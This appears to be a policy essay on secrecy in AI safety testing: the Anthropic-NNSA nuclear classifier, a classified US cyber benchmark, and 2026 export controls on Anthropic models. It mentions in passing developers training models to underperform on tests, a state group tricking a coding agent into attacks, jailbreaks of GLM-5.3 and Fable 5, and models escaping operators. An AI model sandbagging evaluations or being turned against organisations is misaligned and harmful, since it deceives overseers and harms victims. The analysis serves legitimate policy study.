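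Secrecy law makes it very difficult to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons. To test a model on virology, a company can hire virologists, write questions and agree on the right answers. Someone without a clearance can ask a model about weapon design, but cannot know whether the reply is correct. A weapons scientist who does know is not allowed to say, since confirming or correcting the reply could reveal a secret.

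A company can't solve the problem with an ordinary permit either. The Department of Energy gives some private firms permits to see Restricted Data for civilian purposes, but under its *10 CFR 725.6* (1976), those permits never cover the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

### Tests without an answer key

In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, on two sets of nuclear questions. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly about preventing the spread of weapons. The other covered expert knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive. OpenAI concluded that the system could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that it could not assess some steps of the process because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a full evaluation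 would require the Energy Department.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that an outside group questioned Google's model about nuclear and radiological threats and judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The group did not measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

Both companies reached a reassuring conclusion, and they may well be right. OpenAI noted that the material for a bomb is tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide, so knowledge alone does little to help anyone build one. But the two results cannot be compared, and neither company tested its model against the information the law protects.

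### How Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work

Anthropic and the NNSA split the job so that each side could keep its own secrets. The government needed to protect weapons information, and the company needed to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's undated account and press reports describe these steps:

1. From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways to misuse it. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
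2. After a year of this, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the filter.
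5. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the cycle.

The filter can therefore recognise a dangerous line of questioning without containing the answers, just as a customs officer can learn which combinations of equipment to report without learning how to build a bomb.

### The 2025 test

The partners announced the filter on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic said that in preliminary testing the filter caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

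These figures are enough to work out roughly what the test looked like. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts. If a share *p* of the prompts was dangerous, then

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been dangerous, and the filter missed 11 or 12 of them. Only about 80 would have been harmless, which is a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 80.

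Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude has a million harmless conversations about these subjects and 100 dangerous ones, and that the filter catches about 95 of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

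Anthropic did find false alarms once it began running the filter on a percentage of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the filter flagged people only discussing the news. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then identified these as harmless. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude dangerous-looking questions and did not know that it was running. Catching the testers is better evidence than the results from artificial prompts, but it shows only that the filter catches the sort of question a professional tester would ask, and someone trying to avoid notice may behave differently.

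### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the arithmetic and judge whether the procedure makes sense, but they can't rerun the test because Anthropic has published neither the prompts nor the list of warning signs. It is also unclear whether the reported figures come from new prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to adjust the filter. Reusing prompts would make the filter look better than it is.

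The published numbers also measure only how well the filter recognises worrying conversations, not how much useful information about weapons Claude can provide. The NNSA studied this in its year of red-teaming, but those findings are secret. A filter that missed 5% of dangerous conversations would do little harm if Claude had no useful information to give, but would be alarming if it had a great deal.

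Some of the secrecy around AI testing is unrelated to the law. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because those results depended on the company's internal tools and methods.

### The arrangement in 2026

Anthropic described the arrangement most plainly in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in early 2026. The card dates the formal partnership with the NNSA from February 2024, two months earlier than other accounts. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. The NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic decides whether to release the model without seeing the full findings.

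The same document covers biology in more detail than nuclear risk, which gets one paragraph with no numbers. For biology, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus with Claude's help, and counted an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have caused it more concern. It also disclosed that this threshold had been 4.5 in earlier rounds, so the average must now be lower to raise concern. These figures let readers judge whether the new threshold is too lenient.

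Nuclear risk has since become less prominent in some of Anthropic's public documents. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 policy on catastrophic risks, describes the policy's weapons thresholds as chemical and biological. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released later that year, Anthropic summarised its findings under two headings, one for chemical and biological risks and one for autonomy. Yet the framework Anthropic published to comply with a California law still lists nuclear and radiological threats among the risks it assesses. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company considers these threats less urgent or has little that it is allowed to report.

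The work also depends on good relations between one company and the government. On its face, Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology covered the NNSA until a court blocked the ban. Anthropic had offered its method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar filters with the NNSA.

### The *Progressive* case

The best-known attempt to enforce the "born classified" rule against a private citizen came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had used unclassified publications, interviews and tours of weapons plants to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear arms. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish his article, the government sued to stop it.

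Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He disliked stopping a publication in advance, but feared that wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Much of the evidence was secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because these would have restricted what they could publish, so they could not read parts of the case against them.

In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its suit, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The case ended before an appeals court ruled on whether the government may classify an idea that a private person worked out alone.

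Each of Morland's sources was available to the public, and the secret lay in putting them together. A language model trained on much of the world's published text may be able to do the same for anyone who asks, which is what worries people. Removing classified documents from the training data would not prevent this, and the company developing the model would need somebody with a clearance to tell it whether the model had succeeded.

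The lack of a ruling itself deters researchers. A university group that wanted to publish a test of AI models' nuclear knowledge would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether publication was legal, and few universities would pay for that.

### What NSDD-189 protects

Six years later, in September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which instead favored openness. Officials had spent several years trying to keep unclassified American science from reaching the Soviet Union. The directive set a policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Under this policy, if national security requires control over federally funded research, the government should classify it rather than invent vaguer restrictions on unclassified work.

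The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Much of the AI safety work at universities fits this definition. A federally funded professor who finds a new way to detect lying in a language model should be free to publish it, unless the government has classified the project. The rule is valuable because it requires officials to make an explicit decision about classification, which researchers can plan around.

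The directive gives very little protection to testing AI models for nuclear knowledge, though. It makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act. It also separates fundamental research from companies' proprietary research, so it would not cover most testing inside an AI company. Because it is presidential policy and not a law, another president can withdraw it.

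### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The government tried to restrict academic work in cryptography as well as nuclear physics. In the mid-1970s, university researchers in the United States invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Until then, few researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA) had worked on cryptography, and the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break.

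In July 1977 an NSA employee, reportedly writing as a private citizen, warned the main society of electrical engineers that presenting cryptography research could break arms export laws. At a conference that autumn, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers himself because the university's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted it after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, suggested giving his agency the kind of power over cryptography that the Energy Department had over atomic research, which would have made new ciphers born classified too.

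The researchers did not get that law. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, with members from universities and the NSA, recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency could ask for changes and explain why, and authors could refuse. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm the field.

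Open research in cryptography flourished. Researchers founded an international association in 1982, and public-key methods went on to protect online banking, shopping and private messages. Three mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ had discovered the main ideas several years before the Americans who published them, but the agency kept their work secret until 1997, so it did almost nothing for the public in that time.

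Publication made ciphers safer because thousands of people tried to break them and designers could replace the weak ones. This does not by itself show that testing AI models for nuclear knowledge should be open too, because nobody can repair a city's defences in the same way after reading about a bomb. But the filter that Anthropic built is in some respects more like a cipher than a weapon, since outsiders who attacked it would find mistakes that the company could correct. This is an argument for opening the filter to more testers, provided that they can work without learning weapons secrets or showing others how to evade it.

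The dispute over cryptography returned in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three AI companies had told the NSA and the federal testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. It said the Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it, but named no source for the request. The NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). However, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

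If the report is right, officials have gone back to informal requests, but less openly than in 1981. The earlier review system had published terms and a written dissent. This time the discussions stayed private for months before OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat.

### The costs of secrecy and the case for it

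Secrecy harms research in several distinct ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another:

- **No replication.** Another laboratory cannot repeat the NNSA's tests, so a mistake in the prompts or the marking may go unnoticed.
- **No shared baseline.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each tested differently, so nobody can say from the published results whose model is the most dangerous, or whether models are getting worse.
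- **Fewer reviewers.** Only people with the right clearance and a need to know can criticise the full work. Few of them are likely to be experts in both weapons and machine learning, and many foreign scientists cannot qualify at all.
- **No public accountability.** Voters cannot tell whether officials found something alarming and let a release go ahead.

The last cost bothers the Federation of American Scientists, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project helped found. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public has to take a great deal on such faith when AI models are tested for nuclear knowledge.

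The argument against publishing these tests and their results is that publication can itself do harm. A test that measures real weapons knowledge has to contain some of it, and nobody can take the answers back once they are online. Even a result without technical detail could draw attention to an unusually helpful model. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* calls these "information and attention hazards" and says it will release material only after experts have reviewed it.

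Secrecy also has a scientific benefit. If test questions are on the internet, a model may have seen them in training or may look them up, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. OpenAI had this problem with deep research, which could find published solutions to hacking exercises during the test. Keeping questions private avoids this, and the classified cyber benchmark the US government created in 2026 has the same advantage. But a private test does not have to be classified, because a company can keep its questions offline and still let an independent laboratory run them.

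The case for keeping weapon designs secret is much stronger than the case for publishing them. Publication could do enormous and permanent harm, and most people who want to make AI safer don't need the details. The case for secrecy is weaker for information about how models are tested and filtered. The NNSA could have a second group of cleared scientists repeat its tests and publish whether they agreed. It could also give each model a broad public rating on a common scale, unless even that would reveal too much. Anthropic could report how often the filter flags harmless users, which would reveal no weapons information and would show whether engineering students and journalists are being flagged by mistake.

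### The five questions applied to nuclear testing

The partnership protects anyone a nuclear or radiological weapon might kill, whatever their nationality. Anthropic describes the partnership's purpose as national security, but here the state's interest is very close to everyone else's. The secrecy rules also serve the American state more narrowly, because they keep weapon designs from rival governments as well as terrorists.

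The harm being addressed is misuse by people who talk to a model. The NNSA decides what counts as a worrying conversation, while Anthropic decides how the filter applies that judgment and what happens to users it flags.

The filter does not address how nuclear-armed governments use AI in their own weapons programmes, and the NNSA, which runs one of those programmes, is poorly placed to raise the subject. The arrangement also gives little attention to people the filter flags by mistake, who may never find out.

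NNSA staff with the right clearances see the full findings. Anthropic receives a summary, and the public has three percentages from a 2025 test of the filter.

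## The classified US benchmark of 2026 and the halt in public test reports

Tests of AI models for nuclear risks are secret because of a 1954 law. In June 2026 President Trump created a second kind of secret test, which measures how well a model can attack computers, but this time his administration chose the secrecy. A week later the press reported that the White House was restricting the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, and that the centre had to stop publishing its findings. It has published several reports since then, but all are about Chinese models or good practice.

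### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Most of the order Trump signed on 2 June concerns cyber defence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to strengthen government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, through which AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

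One section deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

1. Several agencies build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
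4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although some press accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 October, the government could have it from 1 October. The public would get it after the partners, on a date the company chooses.

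Every step is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence for new models. The legal news site Mondaq reports that officials had considered a window of 90 days. It also says companies may still feel obliged to take part, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny. That is a reasonable expectation, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier for refusing its contract terms.

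Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, but CAISI had already tested unreleased models by agreement with their makers. The order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, while an intelligence agency decides which models the order covers.

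### What the order classifies

The word "classified" appears once in the order, where it describes the benchmarking process. Most of the other secrecy came from later decisions.

| Item | Under the order | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | Classified | Secret |
| Threshold for a covered model | Part of the same process | Classified, according to Axios |
| Results for each model | Officials share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No general release |
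| Voluntary framework | Not labelled classified; no duty to publish | Withheld, partly on national security grounds |
| Names of trusted partners | Not labelled classified; no duty to publish | Withheld, partly on national security grounds |

The order is vague about who decides when sharing results is appropriate. Senator Budd (2026) read it as giving that power to the NSA's director. The sentence about the director's decision follows the words about sharing, but it seems to refer to which models are covered.

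### A framework that only participants could read

The administration finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios that officials did not have to "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified.

Officials then went through the framework with company staff and kept it from everyone else. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the chipmaker Nvidia took part, but uninvited companies knew nothing of the framework's contents. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

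A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favours the large companies, since officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. OpenAI can plan for the review, but a start-up building a model that finds software flaws can't, because it has never seen the terms. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that saw the draft. Those talks help the companies involved, but not researchers or anyone who has yet to found a company.

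### The information lawsuit

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records but allows agencies to refuse on listed grounds. It sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments as defendants, but not the NSA, which sets the threshold.

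The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in those pages beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

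The government did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records, which come to 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

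The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them. A draft order is weak evidence of legal authority, though a purely voluntary scheme may need little authority.

The government is withholding the framework mainly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", an exemption that covers only properly classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that at least some of the material was unclassified. Officials may have classified part of the document later, or the remark may have been imprecise. If the whole framework is classified, only company staff with clearances could lawfully have read it. A court could examine the document in private and order the release of any unclassified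 part. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

Protect Democracy goes further and says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order doesn't give officials that power, but they do have a say in which customers get a powerful model first. A bank that is left out has no published criteria it can use to challenge the decision.

### Whether the testing centre stopped publishing

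The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre, in an article that Budd cites for the order to stop publishing findings on frontier models. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press story saying that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is wrong. The list of publications from NIST shows what appeared before and after the reported order:

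| Kind of publication | September 2025 to May 2026 | June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Assessments of American models | None, except as comparisons | None, except as comparisons |
| Guidance and methods | Several, including a paper on the statistics of model tests | Practices for handling incidents; a draft guide to measuring uplift |

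The centre published three assessments of Chinese models in the nine months before June and three more in the four months from June to September. The first of the later three, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July. The draft guide is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

The missing reports are on American models. The last such report listed covers a joint pre-release test with the British institute and dates from before either body changed its name. The series had therefore ended well before June 2026, so the reported order cannot have stopped it, though it may have kept the centre from resuming it. Most of the centre's evaluations had never been public.

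The reports on Chinese models did become narrower. Those on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cover only cyber capabilities, and the written findings on Kimi K3 refer to the best American systems only as a group. The GLM-5.2 report compares that model with two named American models, but both were already several months old.

No assessment of any model has appeared since 17 September. The Associated Press may have been referring to this gap, which had lasted seven weeks when its story came out. An earlier gap, between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lasted more than four months, so this one is weak evidence of a halt. Most likely, the June instruction was narrower than the press reported, or officials made an exception for Chinese models.

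An innocent explanation for the exception is that anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a government report on it reveals little confidential information, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could expose a company's trade secrets. But the exception also suits an administration that wants American AI to dominate, because the public sees weaknesses in Chinese products and not in American ones.

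### What an outside researcher can still learn

Before June 2026, a researcher could read how a Chinese model compared with named American ones and how the centre had calculated the scores. Much of this information is still public. NIST published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 that describes the benchmarks and test set-up and shows that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

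UK AISI and CAISI are just as frank about the limits of their joint report on Kimi K3. They warn that their simulated company network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so a model that breaks into it might fail against a well-defended company. To keep readers from assuming that ordinary customers get the same help, they also disclose that they tested the American models with safeguards switched off.

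British reports partly make up for the halt in public US ones. In July the AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber ability. The institute estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind and named the American models it used for comparison.

Outsiders cannot learn which American models the NSA has designated as covered, what its benchmark measures, or whether a model did worse than its maker expected. None of this was public before June either, because the benchmark did not exist. Secrecy has therefore grown mainly because the government started new work in secret, and much less because public reports stopped.

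### The case for a secret benchmark

A public cyber benchmark could help attackers. If the government announced that a model was excellent at breaking into the control systems of power stations but poor at attacking phones, a criminal would know which model to use and what to ask it for. Publishing the questions could be more dangerous than publishing the scores, because the NSA knows of software flaws that vendors have not fixed, and a test built on those flaws would reveal them to any reader.

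Developers could also train their models on a public test. A developer that wanted to impress customers would teach its model the answers, while one that wanted to avoid being covered might teach its model to fail, and the government would then underestimate a dangerous system. A secret threshold makes it harder to avoid coverage this way, because the developer does not know how low the model has to score.

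There is also a good reason to keep the trusted partners secret. Foreign spies could use a published list to learn which banks and utilities had early access to a model that can find flaws in widely used software. Some of those companies may be easier to break into than the developer.

### Replies to the case for secrecy

ABC News compared AI testing with American crash tests, in which government researchers drive cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards. Carmakers design their cars to do well in these tests, which mostly makes the cars safer, because a car that protects the dummy will usually protect a person. Training an AI model to do badly on a cyber test, however, may only hide what it can do. Publishing the test questions could also help attackers, whereas a crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash. The comparison is therefore a good argument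 for publishing ratings, which buyers of AI need as much as buyers of cars do, but a poor one for publishing the test questions.

The government's own reports show that test methods can be public too. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks are based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Each task measures how far a model gets, from triggering the flaw to being able to run any code on the target machine. The report gives the results without including any exploits. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

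The two institutes also used private tests, in case models had seen the public ones in training. The NSA could likewise keep its questions secret while publishing a broad score and a description of the skills it tests.

Secrecy also offers limited protection against developers gaming the test, because the order lets officials share assessments with them. Developers have the most to gain from gaming it, yet they are more likely to see the results than university scientists, who have no model to sell and so no such motive.

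The argument about attackers weakens as highly capable models become available to download, because attackers can then measure the models' abilities for themselves. Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported the same kind of ability in a Chinese model that anyone could download. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the federal centre had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

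The government could therefore keep an American model's score secret for about six months, to give defenders a head start, and then publish it. The benchmark questions could stay secret for longer. Keeping the scores secret permanently would mostly withhold information from defenders who are not trusted partners, such as a small hospital deciding how urgently to replace its old software.

### The White House, the Super Intelligence Force and Congress

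The centre now also reports informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The story, carried by ABC News, does not name the office it reports to. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass technology companies, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. Nobody has identified a report that the White House changed, but an informal arrangement leaves few records of such changes.

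When asked about the centre, the White House responded with a statement on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced to coordinate AI policy. The White House said that he had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers. It promised "continued U.S. leadership" for the benefit of Americans, but did not say whether the Force would supervise the centre or publish any test results. In September Trump had also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

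Budd, a Republican like Trump, was the first member of Congress to object to the secrecy. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, he praised the NSA's cyber expertise but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other testers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. By August, other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

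Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would replace the order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies could no longer opt out, but the review's findings would not become public unless Congress also required publication, such as a yearly summary of how many models the NSA had tested and how many were covered.

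### Whom the secret tests serve

The order protects the American government's networks first, then the operators of critical infrastructure and the people who depend on them. A patient in a rural hospital benefits if the hospital gets better defences, and people abroad benefit when a company fixes a flaw in software they also use. Trump's stated aims also include protecting American intellectual property and "global AI dominance", which serve the state and its companies more than anyone else.

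The benchmark covers cyber attacks and the theft of American technology, but not biological weapons, discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots. It may be relevant to loss of control, since a model that can break into computers could use that skill to escape its operators, but the order calls for testing what a model can do, not whether it would obey.

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and officials and developers choose the trusted partners together. The developers still decide whether to take part and how their models behave. There is no evidence that officials have used the scheme to reward political friends, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because they cannot see the criteria or the names.

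Officials with security clearance see the benchmark and the results. Developers see what officials choose to share, and the companies taking part know the framework. The public has the text of the order, a list describing 30 withheld records and the centre's reports on Chinese models.

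## The June 2026 export order: who may study a restricted model

Trump's executive order on frontier models kept test results from people without a security clearance. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export law to keep two AI models from foreigners. The export order did not classify anything about the models, so an American without a clearance could still lawfully use Claude Fable 5, while a British engineer at Anthropic, the company that made it, could not.

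### When giving access counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. Its rule *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person as an export, even when this happens inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

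"Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. According to *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, a release can consist of letting a colleague read a plan, discussing it or giving hands-on training. If a chip design needs a licence for export to China, an American professor in Ohio needs one before showing it to a Chinese student in the same laboratory.

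BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the typical users of these licences. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees. It also exempts fundamental research, which is openly published and protected by Reagan's 1985 directive. That exemption covers much academic science, but a company does not publish a closed model, so a university team probably could not use the exemption to get access to one.

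Officials normally add a product to the control list through a published rule, after inviting comments. BIS can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government does not publish the letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An official can therefore use a private letter to decide, by nationality alone, which members of a research team may use a product.

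### The order by date

- **9 June 2026.** Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that this included the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer.
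- **14 June.** More than 80 cyber security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.
- **23 June.** Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access, as SC Magazine UK reported.
- **26 June.** Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
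- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The letters and the shutdown together had these effects:

| Who | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Order allowed Fable 5, but Anthropic had switched it off | Same | Fable 5 |
| Foreign public | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Neither model | Mythos 5 only | Both models |
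| Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | Neither model | Mythos 5 only | Both models |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5; still waiting for Mythos 5 |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public. This makes some sense because Lutnick was approving a short list of users for Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone who signed up.

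### Foreign military intelligence and a disputed weakness

In his letter, Lutnick based the order on the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

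The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results.

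Anthropic's account calls for some caution because the company had a product to sell and was preparing to list its shares. But it named the other models, which lets outsiders repeat the comparison, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also says that researchers at the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this weakness.

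The government's wider fear was reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked an Anthropic coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Mythos 5 was much more capable than that agent.

The order's reach is harder to justify by that fear. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials could answer that a Russian spy would pose as a Canadian, but such a spy could also pose as an American. That argument therefore supports shutting the model down for everyone or vetting each user, rather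 than restricting access by nationality.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. Export law developed around possession of a technology, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this use as access to a capability rather than possession.

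How far the law reaches depends on what exactly counts as the controlled item:

- If it is the model's weights, the order affects Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights.
- If it is dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyber attack, the government has to show that the company's filters fail to stop it.
- If it is any use of the running model, every foreign user needs a licence, even one who wants help with a poem.

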